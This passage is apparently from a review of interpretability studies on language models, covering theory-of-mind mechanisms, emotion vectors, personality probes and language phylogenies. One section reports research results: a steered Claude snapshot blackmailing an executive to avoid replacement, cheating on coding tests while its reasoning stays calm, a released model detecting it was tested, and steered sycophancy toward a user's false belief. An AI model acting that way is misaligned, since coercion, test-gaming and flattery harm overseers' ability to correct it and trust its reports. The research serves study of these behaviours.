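Because the story has only two drinks, a swap could lead the model to answer "beer" simply by stopping it from answering "coffee". Prakash and colleagues also ran the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three characters, three objects and three contents, and found the same binding and answer lookbacks. This is a harder test because suppressing one answer would still leave two alternatives.

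Another experiment supports the claim that the model makes two copies of the ordering IDs. When the researchers swapped the IDs of the characters and objects while holding the activations at the drinks fixed, the answer changed to the other drink. When they let those activations change too, the answer largely stayed the same. In the cloakroom comparison, changing only the ticket leads to the wrong coat, but if someone changes the number before the attendant makes the copies, the coat and the ticket still match.

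### When one character can see the other

Some CausalToM stories include the sentences "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." In these stories, the correct answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "coffee" instead of "unknown".

To explain this, Prakash and colleagues propose a visibility lookback, in which the model forms a visibility ID while it processes the sentence about who can see whom. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another moves to the later tokens as a pointer. When the pointer and address match, the model brings information about Carla to those later tokens and can use what she did to answer a question about Bob.

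To test this, they copied activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he could not. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" only between layers 10 and 23. Copying those at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, copying either set alone failed, but copying both together worked. This pattern fits the proposed lookback, since changing one copy of an ID without the other would prevent a match.

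It is less certain what the visibility lookback retrieves. When the researchers stopped the visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, the results suggested that the lookback retrieves the ordering ID of the observed character. They call this speculation, and stories with only two characters are not enough to confirm it.

### False beliefs in BigToM

No character in the restaurant story holds a false belief. Each character fills a separate container and nobody changes the contents afterwards, so a character is either right about what a container holds or doesn't know. The test on BigToM matters more than a routine check on a second dataset because BigToM's stories include false beliefs, such as Noor's.

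Prakash and colleagues tested only Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM and describe the evidence as preliminary. They could not repeat every experiment, but the main results were similar. In one example, the correct answer was the first state in a story about a book, "thrilling plot", and the second state in Noor's story, "almond milk". When they copied the last token's activation from the book story into Noor's story between layers 33 and 51, the model answered "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. When they copied it after layer 59, the model answered "thrilling plot". Swapping the information about whether a character had seen the change also switched the answer between the old and new states.

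The "oat milk" result shows that the transferred information is abstract enough to work between unrelated stories. It is more ambiguous than the "beer" result, however, because oat milk both comes first in the story and is what Noor believes is in the pitcher if she misses the swap. A code for "the outdated state" would produce the same answer as a code for "the first state".

The activation directions that carried each kind of information also differed between the two datasets, though the model seems to use a similar procedure in both. The direction found for the answer pointer in CausalToM may therefore not work in BigToM.

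### Beliefs or general bookkeeping

Much of this mechanism would also be useful for questions that don't involve belief. "What did Bob put in the bottle?" has the same answer as the question about his belief, and the binding and answer lookbacks could supply it. The idea of ordering IDs comes from 2024 work by Dai and colleagues on how models link entities to their attributes. The prompt also tells the model that people believe only what they do or see, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model supplied this rule itself. On this evidence, the binding and answer lookbacks are best understood as general ways of tracking information that the models also use for questions about belief.

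Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) separated tracking events from inferring beliefs by giving models a reliable record of the state of the world. State tracking explained most of the remaining difficulty, and belief reasoning accounted for a much smaller gap than the original scores had suggested.

The visibility lookback is more plausibly about belief, because it makes the answer depend on what a character could see. Steele and colleagues confirmed this dependence in other models. When they changed which painter Carol saw, the answer about her belief switched in about 99% of cases. When a story stated the belief directly, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", adding a sentence about what Anna saw changed none of the Qwen models' answers and 5% of Mistral-7B's.

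Steele and colleagues then asked where a model separates belief from reality. They used contexts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They used a learned linear map to find a small part of the activation that controlled which colour the model gave for Anna's belief. The same part controlled the answer about reality almost as well, with 87% to 95% of its normal effect in three models of 7 or 14 billion parameters. They call this part a value slot, which holds a colour but does not determine whether it is a belief or a fact.

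A different part of the activation at the end of the question, which they call a router, determines this. They took it from a sentence about someone's belief about another object of another colour, and inserted it into the neutral question "The cup is", which the models usually answered with the true colour, red. The models switched to "blue" in every case and never gave the colour from the other sentence. As in the "beer" experiment, the inserted activation carried an instruction about where to find the answer, not the answer itself. A separate router made the models answer from reality, and each router had little of the other's effect.

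The models also use these routers when no activations are inserted. Removing the belief router during an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

A probe alone would have been misleading. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality, but the value slot at that word did not use this information to separate the two.

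These experiments are limited to short stories that follow a few templates and are mostly about colours. One secondary control failed on the Qwen models, and Steele and colleagues attribute the failure to slightly unnatural activations. The belief router still worked when they replaced "believes" with "reckons" and "is convinced", though they tested this in only one model.

The router may not be specific to belief. Psychologists control for this problem in children with the false-photograph test, in which someone photographs an object and then moves it, and the child has to say where the object is in the photograph. As with a false belief, the answer differs from the present facts, but the child doesn't have to reason about anyone's mind. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by Steele and colleagues, reports that the same value slot and a shared router also handle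 comparable contexts, including pictures, fiction, counterfactuals and other times. If this holds up, the mechanism separates reality from anything else a text describes, including people's beliefs.

Researchers have also looked for individual components dedicated to theory of mind, as neuroscientists have found single neurons in the human prefrontal cortex that encode other people's beliefs. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that searches for mechanisms inside models, reports "belief heads" in Pythia-1B, attention heads that affect answers when someone in the text holds a belief that conflicts with a fact the model has learned. The system tested the heads by masking them, and the effects of masking tracked the growth of the ability during training. It also found such heads in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo. In 2025 Wu and colleagues identified a sparse pattern of parameters and found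 that disrupting it worsens performance on theory-of-mind tasks.

Damage of this kind shows that a component contributes to the answers, but not that it is dedicated to belief. A head that gives more weight to information in the text than to what the model has learned would also pass the masking test, even though it would help equally with a novel set in an imaginary version of Paris. To support the claim that a component is dedicated to belief, masking it would have to leave answers about fiction, photographs and the contents of containers unaffected.

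A model could still use a general mechanism to track beliefs, just as a person may use ordinary memory to remember who missed a meeting. Psychologists care more about how far the ability extends. With three characters, none of the three models that Prakash and colleagues studied could consistently answer questions that depended on who could see whom. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

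## Emotions, personality traits and rated qualities of words

Besides studying belief, psychologists measure emotions and personality, and researchers have applied three of their instruments to language models.

A word norm is the average rating that many people give a word on a scale. Common scales are concreteness (high for "banana", low for "justice"), valence (how pleasant the word is) and arousal (how much emotional intensity it evokes). "Serene" and "thrilled" both have positive valence, but "thrilled" has higher arousal.

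Psychologists have lists of named emotions and dimensions for arranging them. In 1980, James Russell proposed the affective circumplex, which arranges emotions roughly in a circle around the centre of a plane whose axes are valence and arousal. Excitement is pleasant and intense, calm is pleasant and mild, and fear is unpleasant and intense.

Psychologists measure personality with questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory-2, which Christopher Soto and Oliver John published in 2017, contains 60 short statements about five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. People rate on a five-point scale how well each statement describes them.

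Word norms and emotion lists describe what words and concepts mean to people in general, while a completed questionnaire describes one person. A model could therefore represent the meaning of "anxious" well without having anything that corresponds to an anxious personality.

### Human ratings of words

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) looked for 58 properties of words in ten models. The properties include valence, arousal and concreteness, as well as how often a word occurs, the age at which people learn it and how fast they recognise it. Five of the models are encoders with 304 to 570 million parameters, and five are decoders with 14 to 32 billion. At each layer, they used linear probes to predict a property from a word's activation, with random samples of 4,000 words from a set of 9,966.

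A word's activation depends on the text around it, so Tikhomirova and Wulff compared three ways of obtaining it:

- isolated, with the word as the whole input
- template, with the word inside the question "What is the meaning of the word …?"
- averaged, with the mean activation over 50 web sentences that contain the word.

Adding context made every property easier to predict, and averaging over sentences worked best. Context also changed where a property seemed to be in the network. The probes' scores peaked later and more sharply for isolated words, while with context they stayed at 80–90% of their peak through much of the network. These differences were about as large as those between models. A researcher who used only isolated words might therefore report that valence sits in a few late layers, when the sharp peak came partly from leaving out the context.

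When a profile is this flat, its highest point says little about the rest of it. Tikhomirova and Wulff therefore also calculated a centre of mass:

centre of mass = sum of (relative depth × gain) / sum of gains

The gain is a layer's score minus the score of the worst layer. If four layers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, their gains are 0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their relative depths are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The centre of mass is 0.67, although the best layer is at depth 0.5.

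By this measure, word frequency came early in the network, and valence, concreteness and social meaning came later. With averaged activations, the ordering of the 58 properties correlated above 0.30 between every pair of models, and above 0.70 between some models of the same type. The ordering is therefore better supported than any claim about a particular layer. But many of the properties are correlated, which makes it hard to attribute the ordering to separate concepts. For example, people learn common words early and recognise them quickly, so a probe for one of these properties can succeed by detecting another.

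The scores also depend on an unusual control. Tikhomirova and Wulff measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the mean rating, and negative for worse ones. They calculated selectivity by subtracting the R² on shuffled ratings from the R² on the real ones. The shuffled scores ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting them raises every result. For example, a probe with an R² of 0.5 and a shuffled score of −0.2 gets a selectivity of 0.7. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's random tags, shuffled ratings give a probe nothing to reuse on new words, so this control mainly measures how badly the probe overfits to noise.

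The choice of score matters most for the encoders. The best layer was in the last fifth of the network in 7% of cases when measured by selectivity and in 30% when measured by plain R². The final layer was never the best by selectivity in any model.

### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

Unlike a word norm, which gives a word the same rating in every sentence, an emotion depends on the situation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

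Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write stories of about a paragraph in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. They used 100 topics, such as a student learning that a scholarship application was denied, and 12 stories for each combination of topic and emotion, for a total of 205,200. The prompt prohibited the emotion's name and direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey it through behaviour, sensations, dialogue and circumstances. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for each emotion is the average for its own stories minus the average for the stories about all 171 emotions.

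To remove variation unrelated to emotion, they also ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues. They took the directions along which its activations varied most, enough of them to explain half of the variance, and removed these directions from every emotion vector.

Subtracting the overall mean can make the vectors for opposite emotions much less similar. Suppose the average activation is (5, 1) for happy stories and (5, −1) for sad ones. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.92. Subtracting the mean of the two, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

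In Claude, the vectors for opposite emotions such as joy and sadness had negative similarity. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found no such case in models of 124 million to 3 billion parameters, where the average similarity between emotion vectors was always above 0.35. When vectors of similar length are centred on their own mean, their average similarity must be slightly below zero, so the difference between large and small models may come partly from the baseline each study subtracted. Steering with the vectors changed the output of even the smallest models, sometimes in unexpected ways, as when Qwen produced Chinese words and Gemma produced emoji.

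### Agreement with human ratings, and how little it proves

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions along which the 171 vectors differ most. The first separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions and the second roughly separated intense from mild ones, as in the circumplex. They compared the emotions' positions on these two axes with human ratings for the 45 emotions that also appear in an earlier psychological study.

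*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated this part of the work on the version of the open model Gemma 2 27B that Google had not yet trained as an assistant. Anthropic has not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the same prompt.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the first axis | 26% | 26.7% |
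| Variance along the second axis | 15% | 13.4% |
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The lower valence correlation in Gemma is not clear evidence that the models differ, because with 45 emotions the usual 95% interval around 0.72 runs from about 0.54 to 0.84. The arousal correlation seems to match almost exactly, but Hollowell does not count it as replicated because it appeared only in late layers and only with the full set of 171 emotions. The division of emotions into ten families was also unstable, with about a third of the assignments changing when Hollowell used a different random seed. Because Claude wrote the stories for both models, the replication concerns emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction.

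Much of this structure exists before a model combines any words. In Gemma's table of token vectors, the correlation with human ratings was 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal, so the layers contributed most to arousal, the dimension that failed the stability test. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the geometry surprising. They expected that a simple embedding model might show something similar, and treated the result as a sanity check.

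Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much static word embeddings can capture. These embeddings give each word one fixed vector that reflects the words it tends to appear with, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz used stories covering 12 emotions, which a Qwen model had written from Anthropic's prompt for another replication, and represented each story by the average vector of its words, ignoring their order.

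For each emotion, the averages separated its stories from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 on topics that were not in the training data. They classified 41–51% of stories correctly among 12 emotions, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. A direction built from the emotion's name alone still reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. Banning the emotion's name from the stories therefore does little to rule out word cues, since a story about grief can avoid the word "grief" and still mention a funeral or tears. Barenholtz found the same in human-written online comments, where removing every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered the AUROC by only about one point.

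Barenholtz did not have Anthropic's stories or access to Claude's activations, so the results don't measure how much better Claude does. But they provide a baseline that a study of emotion vectors has to exceed before its decoding results count as evidence about the model's processing.

Barenholtz applied the same test to research on pain. Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) built a "pain direction" in 25 open models by subtracting a set of control sentences that included fear and negative emotion. This removed part of the direction's overlap with those emotions in advance, but they first took the small remaining overlap as a sign that the direction was specific to pain. The second version of their paper used a neutral baseline instead, and the cosine similarity rose from 0.12 to 0.58 for fear and from 0.21 to 0.77 for negative emotion. Static embeddings reproduced this pattern but were worse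 than the language models at separating pain from intense positive experiences, so the models' directions contain something that the averaged static embeddings lack.

### Where the emotion vectors activate

Tests that barely change the wording are better evidence that a vector responds to meaning. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' prompts, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, has no more pain and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. The "terrified" vector became more active at the higher dose in late layers, most of all at the colon just before the model's reply, but showed no clear difference in early layers. A rule based on emotional vocabulary would have detected the user's good mood. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors cannot account for tests like this one.

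Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote messages to which a calm or caring reply would suit better than one that mirrored the user's mood, for example from someone who has just lost a job. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with their activity at the colon before the reply, partly because the prompts were chosen to call for a reply in a different mood. More informatively, activity at the colon predicted the emotional content of the reply better (a correlation of 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

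In dialogues, the same emotion also had two directions, nearly at right angles, one for whoever is speaking and one for the other person. Neither was specific to Claude, since dialogues between a human and an assistant gave almost the same directions as dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2". When a text described one person as calm and another as anxious and later referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again in later layers, much as a model can retrieve a character's belief to answer a question.

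These vectors track the emotion that matters for the next few words. To look for a lasting mood, Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe on dialogues in which a character's emotion might be hidden or irrelevant to the conversation. On held-out dialogues, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the condition, compared with 7% for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of its training data.

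Examples of passages that strongly activate a vector can also mislead. Sofroniew and colleagues present passages in which a vector is highly active on text that fits the emotion, and Hollowell found similar ones for Gemma. Yet at least 52% of Gemma's vectors peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. An emotional passage can raise a vector's activity over a whole stretch of text, so the single most active token is a poor guide to what the vector represents.

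### Steering choices, blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors affect what Claude does. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74).

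They then added a vector to the activations at the words for half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points turns an even choice into a 77% preference. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation (0.85). The added vector may have made the activity itself seem more pleasant, so the result does not necessarily mean that the model was in a different state when it chose.

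The best-known result comes from a blackmail test in which the model plays Alex, an AI system that reads a company's emails. Alex learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with vectors at 5% of the typical size of an activation.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
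| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |

Each row is a separate experiment. The rise from 22% to 72% came from increasing "desperate" alone, though Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, attribute it to more "desperate" and less "calm" together. The figures are for one scenario and an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues used the snapshot because the final version detected that it was being tested and so did not blackmail anyone. The percentages therefore do not estimate how the released model behaves.

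The results for the other vectors make it unlikely that just any disturbance of the activations would have had the same effect. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone does not explain the effect either. Blackmail peaked at a low strength of "angry" and then declined, because at high strength the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations.

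A simpler possible explanation for the effect of the "desperate" vector is that adding it led the model to treat the replacement as a greater emergency, as an extra sentence in the emails could have done. The vector does make words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely when applied directly to the decoder.

The same two vectors also affected cheating on programming tasks. In seven tasks, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. As the researchers moved from strongly subtracting "desperate" to strongly adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to 70%. The same change with "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to 10%. In one example with "desperate" added, the model cheated without any emotional language in its reasoning, so the effect does not depend on the model first writing desperate words and then continuing in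 the same tone.

Pleasant emotions also had drawbacks. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more likely to go along with a user's unlikely claims. When a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, the model normally suggested coincidence, but it encouraged the belief with the "loving" vector added. Subtracting these vectors made the replies harsher.

Outside researchers can't repeat the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. Hollowell's replication did not include steering, and the small-model study did not test blackmail or cheating.

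### The dispute over "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has functional emotions, meaning that it behaves as a person might under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. They say this doesn't imply any subjective experience.

Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion at Harvard and Stanford, object to the term even when it is used without a claim about experience. They argue that emotions have two functions in people, helping to interpret a situation and then reorganising how the mind processes it. Fear, for example, narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last as long as the episode.

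They accept that Claude evaluates context in a way that somewhat resembles human appraisal. But they object that Claude has one consistent vector per emotion, whereas brain studies have found that the same emotion produces variable patterns across people and occasions. They conclude that the vectors are learned meanings of emotion concepts. The contrast with the brain is weaker than it appears, because averaging over 1,200 stories yields one vector per emotion however much the stories differ. Claude also has separate directions for the current speaker and the other person, which is evidence that it represents an emotion in more than one way.

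Goldenberg and Gross's second objection is stronger. Sofroniew and colleagues measured mostly the model's statements and choices, and Goldenberg and Gross reply that any feature of the context can change a model's output. They add that the network's structure stays the same on every run, and that its attention doesn't narrow and the way it weighs information doesn't shift lastingly. They are right about the structure, but nobody in this dispute has measured the effects on attention or whether any shift lasts. A model calculates from its activations how much attention each earlier token receives, so an added vector could change what later layers attend to. Researchers could test whether steering with the "afraid" vector concentrates attention on the threatening part of a text, and whether the effect continues after the steering stops. Goldenberg and Gross ask for roughly this kind of evidence,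 and say that if it existed they would accept that a non-biological system has emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors differ from human emotions, which involve the body, last for some time and belong to one person. The vectors have no bodily counterpart, track the next few words and apply equally to the user, Claude and fictional characters. They add that using invented stories may explain some of these differences, that the vectors probably still contain quirks of those stories, and that Claude may have lasting or self-specific representations that their methods missed.

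The two sides agree that the model represents emotion concepts and that changing these representations changes its behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, also interprets the evidence as support for emotion concepts but not for complete artificial emotions. "Emotion concepts" seems the better description for now, because "functional emotions" suggests that the representations play the role that emotions play in people, and the experiments have tested only part of that role.

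### Neurons for the Big Five

In *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), Harada and Hamada gave models each of the 60 statements in the Big Five Inventory-2, with an instruction to name the trait the statement belongs to, and trained linear probes on the activation at the last token. Because there were so few statements, they trained each probe on 59 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for all 60. In models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy rose steeply in the first fifth of the layers and stayed high to the end.

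The probe predicts which trait a statement is about, not how extraverted the model or the statement is. The inventory has items for both ends of each trait, so statements about being outgoing and about being quiet are both labelled "extraversion". A probe could reach high accuracy by detecting that both concern sociability. The model is also instructed to name the trait, so it may already be computing that answer at the last token.

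Harada and Hamada then looked in the MLPs for single units that respond to one trait. For each unit, they ranked the 60 statements by how strongly each one activated it, then scored the unit by how close to the top the statements for that trait were. In Llama 3 8B, the highest-scoring units were concentrated in layers 6–11 and 16–19. The sets of units for different traits overlapped less than chance would predict.

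Both findings are weaker than they sound. The model has about 459,000 such units, so with only 60 statements, many would rank one trait's statements highly by chance. Some of the low overlap follows from the ranking itself, because a unit that places extraversion statements at the top has to place the others lower. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that their method does not look for units that traits share.

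To test whether the units influence the result, they changed the top 30% of them, setting the units for a target trait to very high values and the units for the statement's true trait to very low ones. They then measured how often the result changed to the target trait.

| What they measured | Units changed | Changes to the target trait |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's reading at layer 16 | 30% of the units at layer 16 | Over 80% for some traits |
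| The trait the model names | 30% of the units in the whole model | Up to about 50% |
| The trait the model names | Units at layer 16 only | Close to zero |

The gap is clearest in the first and last rows. Changes at layer 16 redirected the probe but had almost no effect on the answer. Even changing about 138,000 units throughout the model had mixed results. Extraversion was the easiest trait to induce, and attempts to induce agreeableness or negative emotionality often led the model to answer "extraversion" instead. Harada and Hamada suggest that processing elsewhere in the network counteracts the change. The units may also affect the probe's output more than the model's answers, since the researchers used the same 60 statements to select the units, set their new values and train the probe.

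In the paper, "generation" means choosing one trait name from a list of five. The experiments therefore do not show whether changing these units would make a model write like a more extraverted or more conscientious person.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) derive persona vectors from a model's behaviour instead of a questionnaire. They have the model answer the same questions under instructions that encourage a trait, such as sycophancy, and under instructions that discourage it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of answers. Because it comes from text in which the model displays the trait, it is closer to what people usually mean by a model's personality than a label for questionnaire items is. Chen and colleagues also tested steering on free responses, which Harada and Hamada did not.

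The drawback is a weaker link to psychology. The Big Five are based on decades of research on people, including work on how to tell one trait from another. "Evil", another of Chen and colleagues' traits, has no comparable psychological measure, and a language model judges whether a response displays it.

The difference in method may explain a disagreement about which layers hold trait information. Harada and Hamada found it early in the network, while two 2025 studies of personas, by Ju and colleagues and by Cintas and colleagues, found it mainly in middle or later layers. Harada and Hamada attribute this to the task, since a model can recognise what a statement is about before it prepares a reply in a particular character. Tikhomirova and Wulff's results are a reason for caution, because changing how researchers extract the activations can also change the layer in which information appears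 to be found.

### What a questionnaire measures in a model

Psychologists trust Big Five questionnaires because people who agree with one statement about a trait tend to agree with the other statements about it, and because people's scores are fairly stable and help to predict their behaviour. These patterns do not necessarily hold for a language model.

Consistent answers to a personality questionnaire are weak evidence that a model has the trait being measured. Harada and Hamada found that even models with 2 or 3 billion parameters represent which trait a statement belongs to. A model that recognises the agreeableness items could therefore answer them all consistently without any general tendency to be agreeable. People can also guess what a questionnaire measures, but a model may have seen the questionnaire and its scoring instructions many times in training.

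The answers may also reflect social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that sound good. Salecha and colleagues, whom Harada and Hamada cite, reported in 2024 that language models show this bias in Big Five surveys, much as people do. Developers train assistants to be cooperative and considerate. A high agreeableness score could come from that training, which also shapes the model's ordinary behaviour, or only from a preference for agreeable-sounding answers, and the score alone doesn't show which.

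The structure of the traits is a further problem, because psychologists derived it from differences between people. People who score high on agreeableness, for example, tend to score high on conscientiousness too. In Llama 3, the units for these two traits overlapped relatively little, which Harada and Hamada take as a sign that correlated scores and shared units are different kinds of relatedness. To calculate comparable correlations for models, researchers would need scores from many models, or from one model in many roles. Correlations across one model's roles might reproduce descriptions of human personalities in the training text.

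A questionnaire score would mean more if it predicted behaviour that does not resemble the questions. For example, a conscientiousness score could be tested against whether a model checks its code before submitting it. A model's descriptions of itself may be unreliable, since steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat on a task while its written reasoning stayed calm.

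## Evolutionary trees of languages and species

Descent from a common ancestor is a historical fact, but linguists and biologists mostly have to infer it from the languages and species that exist today. They present the result as a phylogeny, a tree whose tips are languages or species and whose forks are their common ancestors. Researchers have looked for such trees in models of text, DNA and proteins.

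### What a phylogeny contains

A phylogeny's topology is its order of branching, which determines which tips are most closely related. The branch lengths measure the amount of change or time between one fork and the next. Suppose species A and B each lie 2 units from their common ancestor, which lies 3 units from an older ancestor, and species C lies 5 units from that older ancestor. The topology groups A with B and leaves C outside. The patristic distance between two tips is the sum of the branch lengths on the path between them. It is 2 + 2 = 4 for A and B, and 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 for A and C.

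Researchers can also infer a tree from a table of distances. UPGMA, a standard method, repeatedly merges the two closest groups and assumes that all tips are equally far from the root. Neighbour joining starts with every tip attached to one central point, adds groupings step by step, and allows some branches to change faster than others. Both methods produce a tree from any table of distances, even a meaningless one, so researchers have to compare the result with a tree based on other evidence.

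The most similar languages are not always the most closely related. Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, give the example of Norwegian, which descends from Old West Norse, as Icelandic does. Danish descends from Old East Norse, yet Danish and Norwegian readers can largely understand each other's languages, while Norwegian and Icelandic speakers can't understand each other. A model that represented only how similar languages are would therefore pair Norwegian with Danish instead of Icelandic, its closer relative in the family tree.

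### Translated words in multilingual BERT

*Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological Signals* (Rama, Beinborn and Eger, 2020) studied multilingual BERT, whose training data did not mark which words were translations of each other. The study used lists of words for the same concepts in many languages. The list from PanLex, a large but uneven database, covers 207 concepts in 99 of the model's 104 languages. NorthEuraLex, which linguists transcribed, covers 1,016 concepts in 54 of the 104.

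They gave the model one word at a time and saved its activation at every layer. They then calculated the distance between languages i and j:

dist(i, j) = (1/N) × sum over k of d(v_k(i), v_k(j))

Here N is the number of concepts, v_k(i) is the activation for language i's word for concept k, and d is the cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine similarity. If the Spanish and Italian words for three concepts were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 apart, the distance between the languages would be 0.2.

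Rama and colleagues turned these distances into trees and compared them with Glottolog, an expert classification of languages. They used sets of four languages that Glottolog divides into two related pairs, such as Spanish and Italian against Russian and Ukrainian. The quartet distance is the share of these sets that the model's tree divides differently. Since there are three ways to split four languages into two pairs, a tree with shuffled labels would have a quartet distance of about 0.67.

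| Word list | Best UPGMA tree | Best neighbour-joining tree |
|---|---|---|
| PanLex | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| NorthEuraLex | 0.26 | 0.31 |

These are the best scores from any layer, so they make the results look somewhat better than they are, but all are far below 0.67. The activations clearly contain information that correlates with language family. It is harder to tell whether family itself is responsible, because related languages also tend to be spoken near each other and to share a script.

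A two-dimensional plot of the distances at layer 2 showed both patterns. The Romance languages formed a group. The Dravidian languages Tamil, Malayalam and Telugu appeared near Hindi and Bengali, which are Indo-European but from the same region. Russian and Ukrainian appeared with the Turkic languages Azeri and Kazakh when these were written in Cyrillic script. However, Azeri word lists in different scripts were close together, so script can't fully explain the groupings.

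To separate these influences, Rama and colleagues used family, geography, grammar and sounds in a regression to predict the distances between languages in the model. Family was the strongest predictor, and geography was never significant with PanLex. The regression explained 23–41% of the variation in distances for PanLex and 30–55% for NorthEuraLex, depending on the layer.

The distances probably reflect the form of words more than their meaning. Rama and colleagues tested whether a word's nearest neighbour in another language was its translation, using a score that is 1 when the translation always ranks first. Random guessing would score 0.03. The model averaged 0.16 but scored 0.98 for Bosnian and Croatian, which share most of their words. The researchers warned against using their results to support theories about how meaning relates to language descent.

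Word forms alone can produce a good tree. *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (Wientzek, 2026) compared phonetic transcriptions of words in 3,399 language varieties. Counting the changes needed to turn one word into another gave a quartet distance of 0.047. Wientzek's neural network, trained on these transcriptions without information about language families, lowered it to 0.035. These scores cannot be compared directly with BERT's because the languages differ, but they show that a study of a language model needs a baseline that uses only word forms.

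The trees are also less accurate within families than the low overall scores suggest. Most sets of four languages in a worldwide sample come from at least two families, so a tree can score well by separating the families. Within families of more than 50 languages, Wientzek's average quartet distance was about 0.12.

### Trees from whole sentences

Rakshit and colleagues tested 12 models on 7,500 web sentences in each of 38 Indo-European languages, instead of on single words. For each layer, they chose random reference directions, measured how strongly every token's activation pointed towards each one, and averaged over all tokens to get a profile of the language. They defined the distance between two languages as the difference between their profiles, averaged over layers, and built a tree from the distances with UPGMA clustering.

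They compared these trees with a 2023 tree by Heggarty and colleagues, which was based on expert judgements about which words share an ancestor. They treated it as a tree of similarity and did not claim that it matches the true history, because shared ancestry and borrowing can look alike in such data.

In XLM-RoBERTa, one of the better models, the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages formed separate groups. The two Baltic languages split the Slavic group, and Greek was paired with Welsh, an error that also appeared in multilingual BERT and a small Pythia model. Slavic languages written in Cyrillic were separated from those in Latin script, but Hindi and Urdu were grouped together despite their different scripts. Rakshit and colleagues conclude that script affects the grouping less than relatedness does. They did not translate the same sentences into every language, so differences in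 topic may also have affected the grouping.

In two Pythia models, the distances began to match the reference tree as early as training step 100. Rakshit and colleagues see this as a sign that networks learn broad distinctions before subtle ones. But the match would also appear early if it depended mostly on simple statistics, such as which word fragments each language uses. Running the same analysis on untrained networks would show how much of the match requires any learning.

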